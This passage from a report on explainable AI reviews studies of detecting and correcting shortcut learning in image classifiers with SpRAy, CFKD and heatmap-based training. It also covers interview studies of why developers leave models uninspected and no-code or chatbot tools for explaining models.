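To demonstrate the packages, Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis. The map for "bird" was one even cloud, while the map for "horse" had several small clusters off to one side. They opened one cluster and saw that every photograph in it had the same copyright notice. The other small clusters had different notices. In some heatmaps, parts of the horse counted against the class "horse".

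They interpret an even cloud like the one for "bird" as a sign that the classifier has learned a coherent and robust strategy, but it could also mean that nearly every image contains the same shortcut. If every bird in a dataset appeared against the sky, as in the experiment with birds and bamboo, the heatmaps of a network that relied on the sky might well form a single cloud too. SpRAy is therefore best suited to shortcuts that affect only part of a class.

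Ecosyste.ms carries the project's own description of ViRelAy, according to which it supports only image data.

### A test with very small groups

Delzer and Bender (April 2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They wanted to know whether its clusters could identify which images contain a shortcut, because many methods for correcting a model need this information.

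The experiments used five image datasets with two classes each. Four had 1,000 images for training and validation, 500 per class, and came in two versions. In the first version, the shortcut pointed to the right class for 98% of images, which left a group of ten exceptions in each class. In the second, it pointed to the right class for half the images in one class and all but ten in the other. The fifth dataset, images of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut and more than 100 images in its smallest group.

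The table shows how many images in each rare-group cluster really belonged there, worked out from the study's percentages.

| Task | Shortcut | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square bright or dark? | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10; 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30; 7 of 12 | No usable clusters |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | No usable clusters | No usable clusters |
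| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour tint from the hospital's equipment | 8 of 11 in one class; nothing usable in the other | 9 of 11 |
| Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | 70 of 92; 92 of 145 | Not tested |

SpRAy worked well only for the artificial squares and failed completely on gender, the most complex shortcut. The poor result for the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender, since SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag on horse photographs. But only some of the horse photographs had the tag, whereas this watermark was in every photograph and only its opacity varied. The groups were also much smaller, as ten exceptions are 2% of a class, while a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

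Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand in ViRelAy after trying many settings. The choice of network layer for the heatmaps mattered most. A middle layer gave the clearest groups for the squares, while layers near the output were usually better for the other datasets. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person didn't necessarily produce good clusters. The researchers also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would reach the same results.

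Some of SpRAy's failures may have uncovered other real shortcuts, which would make them successes from a developer's point of view. It grouped together tissue images with a black bar across them, and the bar happened to appear in only one class. It often grouped the photographs of blond people by background colour. The researchers had no labels to check whether either was a real shortcut.

### Correcting a model after finding a shortcut

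Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of correcting the trained networks. Four of them need to know which images contain the shortcut:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut, much as TCAV does for a concept, and removes that component from every image's activations.
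- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction but continues training with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works without group labels. Software alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the correct class has changed too. Suppose the software makes the watermark on an unsmiling face more opaque, and the network switches to "smiling". The teacher says the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training data with the label "not smiling". Enough such examples make the watermark a worse predictor of the label, so the network has to use the mouth.

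Most images follow the shortcut, so a network that relies on it can still have high ordinary accuracy. On the squares with two rare groups, the uncorrected network was 97.5% accurate on validation images. Delzer and Bender therefore averaged the accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, which gave 51.1% on test images. In the results below, the methods that need group labels use the true ones.

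| Dataset and number of rare groups | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
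| Blond, one | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, two | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, one | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was best in six of the nine cases, and the three methods based on explanations (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) did better on average than the other two. None of them removed the problem. In the smiling-faces case with two rare groups, CFKD still classified only 51.2% of its worst group correctly.

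When the labels came from SpRAy's clusters, the researchers could run only five of the nine cases. CFKD, which doesn't use the labels, was best in four of them. P-ClArC still improved every network, but RR-ClArC became erratic. On the follicles, its score fell from 79.8% with true labels to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Part of the trouble was that most validation sets contained just two images from each rare group, which made it hard to choose between versions of a corrected network.

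The comparison probably favors CFKD. Bender helped develop it, and its teacher in these experiments was another network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. A human teacher would have to judge four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. CFKD also took the most computing time. DFR was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen, but here it reused training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly.

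CFKD has one advantage when the shortcut is unknown. The teacher only has to know what a smile looks like, and the altered photographs show that the network responds to the watermark.

### Training a model to have better heatmaps

Another way to correct a model is to mark the relevant part of each image and train the network until its heatmaps highlight that part. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes what the network relies on or only how its heatmaps look.

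One experiment trained networks to recognise pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour tint over the whole image, and it matched the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. The experiment then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

Two of the methods added a penalty based on the heatmap to the usual training loss:

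loss = classification loss + λ × heatmap penalty

The penalty, weighted by λ, was either the share of the heatmap outside the clothes or the mismatch between the heatmap and the outline of the clothes. A different method trained the network on both the original images and copies with everything except the clothes blanked out, without penalizing the heatmaps.

The heatmap penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothes alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the heatmaps less. These gains may be slightly overstated, because for each method the researchers reported the value of λ that did best on that same test.

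The researchers also showed the networks images that contained only the clothes or only the shortcut. Training on the clothes alone made the networks rely more on the clothes when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It helped much less with the colour tint, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothes.

A developer who trains a network to produce sensible heatmaps can't use the same kind of heatmap to check the result. In one case with the coloured square, Dembinsky and colleagues found that a combination of methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, and made the heatmaps look better. But the heatmaps became worse at predicting which pixels affected the output. Their explanation is that training had shifted the heatmaps towards the clothes more than it had shifted the network's behaviour.

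Both 2026 studies suggest that adding images in which the shortcut is absent or misleading corrects a model more reliably than adjusting its explanations. Either way, the developer should test the corrected model on such images.

### What the method demands

SpRAy with LRP needs access to the model's internals and a large set of images. Zennit and CoRelAy require Python, but people who don't program can explore the results in ViRelAy. Computing time is modest, since each heatmap takes about one forward and one backward pass. Anders and colleagues report using the packages on millions of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

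Spectral Relevance Analysis is more demanding statistically, because the user has to choose LRP rules, a layer, a way of shrinking the heatmaps, and settings for the clustering and the map. Delzer and Bender found no settings that worked for every dataset, and a developer who doesn't already know what the shortcut is has nothing to test the settings against.

Most of the remaining effort is human inspection. The software can put 30 photographs in a cluster, but a person has to notice what they have in common and decide whether it is a legitimate criterion. A copyright tag clearly isn't one, but a hurdle is harder to judge because it often appears with horses without being part of one. On tissue images, recognising that a purple tint comes from the equipment and not the disease requires knowing how laboratories stain and scan samples. The person must then edit some images and rerun the model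 to confirm the suspicion. In the horse, aeroplane and 2026 tests, researchers who knew the method well did this inspection themselves, so the results don't show how often an ordinary developer would spot an unfamiliar shortcut.

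## Why many developers do not inspect their models, and tools that ask less of them

The researchers who tested SpRAy knew the method well and did a lot of manual work on its clusters. But a developer with a model to deliver may not know how to examine what it relies on, or may see no reason to do the extra work.

Three interview studies show this in practice. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, mostly data scientists and machine learning engineers. They recruited people who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain their models to others, so the study mainly describes the obstacles people face when they try to understand or explain a model.

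*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) covers about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams used no explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led the interviews with this group and asked whether explanations would help, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

Both studies leaned towards well-resourced organisations. Hopkins and Booth therefore interviewed 17 people for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021). The interviewees worked at start-ups, smaller companies, a city government and similar places, some of which had fewer than 15 employees.

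None of these samples is random. The interviews are good evidence about why developers leave models unexamined, but they can't show how many do.

### Not knowing what to ask

The data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted to know why a model performed badly. They hoped to find the inputs on which it failed, decide what data to collect next and drop redundant features. One wondered whether 5 features would work as well as 60. Most of these questions start from a fault someone has already noticed. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag but gets 95% of its test photographs right, its developer has no such fault to prompt them.

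Bhatt and colleagues conclude that organisations lack a framework for deciding why they want an explanation. In some, the demand came from senior staff. One research scientist said "higher-ups" had strongly advised and marketed explainability, and it sometimes became a formality.

*Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) reports that practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training, yet seldom used them. The paper suggests that few people know which tools exist, or that the tools don't suit their problems.

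Developers sometimes raise explainability unprompted. In *Do ML Experts Discuss Explainability for AI Systems?*, Ferreira and Monteiro (2020) observed two planning sessions at an industrial laboratory, where 11 people discussed a tool for interpreting seismic images. Explainability wasn't on the agenda, but concerns about it came up in both developers' and researchers' plans for the tool. Four participants had already taken part in a study that discussed explainability, so they may have been primed to think about it. Talking about explanations at the planning stage is also much easier than examining a finished model.

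Coworkers who know the subject can suggest questions that developers would not think to ask about a model. Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for domain experts, product managers and auditors, who find problems that the people who built the model overlook. They can also help before training. For example, a data scientist at a bank asked business staff what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the list of variables with them.

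A consultant in the same study said that the top few features are usually banal and that the surprises tend to start around the fifth or sixth. A developer who glances at only the three longest bars in a feature importance chart may therefore see nothing odd and stop too early.

### Missing statistical knowledge

Some developers know what they want to ask but can't interpret the answer. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), based on 15 expert interviews, describes a "double black box", in which the explanation method is as mysterious to its user as the model. According to the paper, this happens because users lack expertise in the methods, and one proposed remedy is training.

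Expertise in another field doesn't necessarily make explanations of a model easier to understand. For *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software researchers examined LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier that detects a kind of design problem in software projects. One thought SHAP gave better insight but called its plot "much more confusing" for people without machine learning expertise. Five preferred LIME overall, citing its clarity and ease of use.

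People who already use explanation methods have trouble too. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of them. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |
| Had difficulty explaining the results to end users | 15 |
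| Had trouble fitting the method into their workflow | 13 |
| Found the choice of parameters unclear | 9 |
| Didn't check whether the explanation matched the model, or assumed that it did | 8 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| Chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it | 10 |

Even so, 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that users can be enthusiastic about explanations while misusing them. The sample did not include people who had never got a method working, so the difficulties are probably greater among developers in general.

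Some developers are reluctant to use explanation methods because they understand them well. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile, depending on the seed", since it gave very different results on each run. SHAP was more consistent, but the data scientist wasn't sure it was good enough. This user may be right not to rely on LIME, and more training wouldn't change their mind.

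### Software, time and incentives

Explainability packages are often easier to install than to use. Hong and colleagues heard that methods from universities lacked dependable software, and that tools couldn't be adapted to a company's systems or handle the size of its data. A consulting firm that used Shapley values told Hopkins and Booth that it had to design a separate interface for each type of data, and that clients still didn't know how to interpret the values.

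*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) gathered 989 reported issues and 3,223 comments from the public pages of 11 fairness libraries. Two other libraries had no reported issues, perhaps only because hardly anyone used them.

Inspecting models can be worthwhile but hard to keep up, as a company that analyses videos of drivers found. Its engineers used heatmaps to check a smile detector and a detector of raised cheeks. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, and the heatmaps showed that the cheek detector relied on the mouth. But the company had about 100 million video frames, and averaging heatmaps across them produced nothing meaningful. It considered clustering the heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

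The company partly solved this problem by training one neural network for each sign of drowsiness that experts consider important, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and feeding the results into a simple model. Engineers can then see how each sign contributes to the final prediction, although each network remains a black box.

Smaller organisations have fewer resources to inspect their models. A start-up that analyses videos of dogs told Hopkins and Booth that it couldn't afford to train several models on the same data and pick the best. Each retraining caused unpredictable drops in performance. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained models can also differ in what they rely on, so such a company would need to repeat any inspection after every update.

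Developers often have incentives to prioritise other work over inspecting their models. Two of the 17 interviews in Hopkins and Booth indicated that teams use accuracy figures to satisfy investors, which can make more diverse training data a lower priority. *Transparent AI* (2025) argues that organisations with tight budgets or deadlines may treat interpretability as a luxury, and that some people resist it because it could expose errors in existing processes. It gives no data on how common such resistance is.

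Regulation can give developers a reason to examine a model that seems to work. Some of the data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that financial firms, for example, have to audit their models internally before deployment. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed also named compliance as a main reason for interpretability, but only three of the 34 people in the 2026 survey gave it as a goal. The difference may come from who took part, since eight of Hong and colleagues' 22 interviewees worked in banking, finance or healthcare.

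### Trusting the accuracy figure, or somebody else's model

A healthcare start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study believed it was protected from blind spots because its training and test images came from the same imaging devices. But any shortcut the devices introduce will work equally well on both sets, like the copyright tag in the horse example. Testing on images from another hospital's devices would be more informative.

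The start-up also argued that explanations weren't necessary because its product only helps a human diagnose a patient. That argument depends on the human catching the product's errors. Hopkins and Booth cite research in which people deferred to a model's predictions even when they could have done better on their own.

Companies that buy models can find them hard to inspect. A real estate company considered Amazon's ready-made models "good products" but stopped using proprietary models because it couldn't easily inspect them when something went wrong. Undocumented changes to outside services also introduced errors into its data. An explanation computed before such a change may be wrong afterwards, and the customer may not know about the change.

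LIME and KernelSHAP work on such models, but the queries may cost money. At a hypothetical one cent per prediction, a LIME explanation that uses 5,000 altered copies of the input would cost $50. Explaining 100 predictions would cost $5,000, which a small company might not want to spend on a model that appears to work.

Two language-learning start-ups considered paying for Google Translate but decided to build their own models, partly because of the cost and partly because they worried about flexibility and transparency. Building a model gives a company access to the model's internals, but the company still needs the time and skill to examine them.

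### The case for testing without explanations

Some developers have considered explanation tools and decided they don't need them. Five of the people Hopkins and Booth interviewed said they could learn enough by trying sets of inputs and looking at the outputs. This, along with careful documentation and versioning, settled their concerns about black boxes. They were most relaxed when they thought little harm was possible. One, at a shopping company, didn't "mind the unknown of black box" unless it caused harm.

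A colleague at the same company described a case where this worked. The team had trained a recommendation model to get as many clicks as possible, and it started to recommend blurry pictures and odd content. These recommendations met the training goal but were no use to customers. The team noticed the problem in the outputs and introduced stricter testing.

The experiments in earlier sections support this approach. Researchers edited inputs to confirm what they suspected from heatmaps, and in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment the group without ready-made explanations did best. Versioning also helps because developers can run the same tests on the old and new models and see which outputs changed.

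The main weakness is that people test only for the problems they can imagine. The shopping team could see blurry pictures on the screen, but a hospital tag that affects one diagnosis in fifty would be much harder to spot. Explanation methods often miss unknown shortcuts too, but they can draw attention to something the developer hadn't considered.

Hopkins and Booth also object that developers are poor judges of how much harm is possible. The healthcare start-up called its blind spots low risk because the worst outcome was a $300 procedure when one costing $50 to $60 would have been enough, but a patient who had to pay for the more expensive procedure might not consider that low risk. Even a model that recommends shirts could do harm if it consistently ranked minority-owned brands lower.

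Testing alone seems adequate for uses like a shop's recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed. It is harder to defend for medical diagnosis, because the developer may never find out that the model was wrong.

### DashAI: explanations without code

Removing the need to program is one way to get more people to inspect their models. DashAI is a free program that lets users load a table, train a classifier and explain its predictions by pointing and clicking. Users don't need to have a trained model already, a requirement that was one reason the What-If Tool's developers narrowed their audience.

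The program offers partial dependence plots, KernelSHAP and permutation feature importance. The last shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's performance falls. If shuffling people's ages lowers accuracy from 85% to 75%, age has an importance of 10 percentage points.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested DashAI with ten novices and ten machine learning experts. In sessions of about an hour, participants watched a video on how to set up and interpret the explanations, then explained a model that predicts which customers will leave a company.

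| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Open the explanation page | 100% |
| Produce and interpret permutation importance | 100% |
| Produce and interpret a partial dependence plot | 90% |
| Produce and interpret a KernelSHAP explanation | 80% |
| Compare all three | 90% |

The paper reports these rates for 20 people, but according to its task list, one group of ten received the three separate explanations and the other group received the comparison. The 80% for KernelSHAP therefore probably means eight out of ten people.

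Novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical of how detailed and complete they were. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). In a separate questionnaire, novices also seemed to trust the system more, but the questionnaire's reliability score was 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The pattern is plausible, though 20 people are too few to establish it.

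The success rates show that people can operate the software. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone understood the model, because a task counted as complete once the explanation was on the screen and the participant had interpreted it aloud. Abarca and colleagues don't report checking whether the interpretations were right.

Someone may interpret a model's results correctly and still miss a serious flaw. Suppose a telephone company's table has a column called "final bill sent", which staff fill in after a customer has left. A classifier trained on it will appear to perform very well but will be useless for predicting who is about to leave. A participant could produce the importance chart, correctly say that "final bill sent" matters most, and be satisfied. To find the flaw, someone has to ask when the company fills in that column.

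Satisfaction is an equally poor guide. The questionnaire measures only whether people feel they understand how the model works. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence and their sense that they could predict the system. However, everyone answered the questions after seeing explanations, so the study had no baseline for measuring improvement.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, shows that people can be satisfied with explanations without understanding the model. Weber damaged a dataset of Californian house prices by replacing some of the income figures for expensive areas and swapping the column names for longitude and number of households. The explanations then implied that latitude was important and longitude wasn't, which makes little sense for a location. Of 21 participants, two found one of the faults with SHAP and one found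 a fault with LIME. Yet participants generally felt that they understood the model and had confidence in it, like the over-trusting data scientists in the InterpretML experiments.

Two-thirds of Weber's participants were computer science students, so experienced developers might have found more. Another of Weber's surveys, of 17 people, found that those with several years of data science experience were more confident about interpreting LIME and SHAP. Weber suspects that experts mainly use the tools to confirm what they already believe. If so, the tools would be least useful to people who don't already know where to look.

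### Explanation Navigator: correcting a misreading

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tells people when the explanation they are viewing can't answer their question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026) designed it after interviewing nine people with no machine learning training about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit.

Participants saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score changes as each feature varies. They usually read the displayed information correctly, but when a question went beyond that information, they answered it with a plausible rule they had made up. For example, all nine used the shape or size of the curves to decide which features had mattered most to the applicant's score.

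The invented income model from the start of this report shows why this fails. An extra year of education adds 0.4 to the score and an extra year of age only 0.04, so education has a much steeper line. If SHAP compares a 60-year-old with 10 years of education to a background population that averages 38 years of age and 10 years of education, it credits age with 0.04 × 22 = 0.88. Despite its steeper line, education contributes 0 to the difference in score, because this person's education is exactly average.

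Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. One participant guessed the feature ranking from the curves, saw what looked like the same ranking in the SHAP chart, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. An early chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many misreadings uncorrected because it never pointed out the error in the original inference.

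The finished system therefore works in four steps:

1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer this, using written notes on what each method is for, how it works and what it can't show.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says so and gives the reason.
4. It then runs a method that can answer the question and displays the result.

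Ordinary program code computes the explanations, and the language model only chooses the method and writes the reply, so the model can't invent the numbers in a chart. It could still describe them badly.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP values or curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it, another had a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last had the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

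Without the chatbot, everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people chose that answer.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that states the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who used the full Navigator also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so these results don't seem to come from people becoming suspicious of every question. With SHAP values, for instance, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

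Some of the improvement over the group without a chatbot may come from extra practice, since that group spent about ten minutes on the study and the others about sixteen. Practice is a harder way to explain the gap between the two chatbots, because their users took almost the same time. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that offers another explanation without first stating the limits of the current one, so it is unclear how much the warning adds once people have the right explanation. The interviews suggest that it matters, but only nine people took part.

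After using the full system, participants still got more than a third of the questions that couldn't be answered from the explanation wrong. They weren't developers, and the study measured how well they understood an explanation without requiring them to find out whether the credit model relied on something it shouldn't.

### What an AI assistant takes over

The Navigator's language model picks an explanation method, runs it and describes the result, so users don't have to write code or know the method's name. Users asked 11 or 12 questions on average, and 77.5% of these went beyond the explanation on the screen.

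An assistant reduces the five demands on the user unequally:

- It removes most of the programming for the person asking the questions. Somebody still has to connect the assistant to the model and the data, and the Navigator also needs notes written for each explanation method.
- It reduces the statistical knowledge that users need, especially for choosing a method and recognising its limits. Users then depend on the notes being correct and on the language model applying them properly.
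- It doesn't provide access to a model that a vendor keeps sealed. The software still has to be able to run the model.
- It doesn't make the calculations any cheaper. An assistant that answers a dozen questions may run more explanations than a developer working alone would.
- It doesn't remove the need for someone who knows the subject. A language model might guess from its name that "final bill sent" is a suspicious column, but only the company's staff can say when they fill it in.

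Practical failures can undo the benefits of these tools. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) describes a chatbot for analysing computer logs, combined with Captum and with BERTViz, which displays a language model's attention patterns. Ten of 13 users found the chatbot easy to talk to, and they valued its written explanations. But some reported that Captum timed out or that BERTViz showed nothing, and many found the attention reports too technical.

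Combining a chatbot with software that examines the model is risky because the chatbot can produce a fluent explanation even when the software has failed. The explanation may then describe what a sensible classifier would look for, when the developer needs to find out whether this one relies on a shortcut. The chatbot should therefore show which calculation supports each statement and say when a calculation didn't run.

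An assistant could also raise questions that developers don't think to ask. Li and colleagues' image-testing agent already proposes its own hypotheses, whereas the Navigator responds only when the user asks something. A useful next experiment would be to give developers a model with a hidden flaw, such as the telephone company's, and compare how many find it with and without an assistant.
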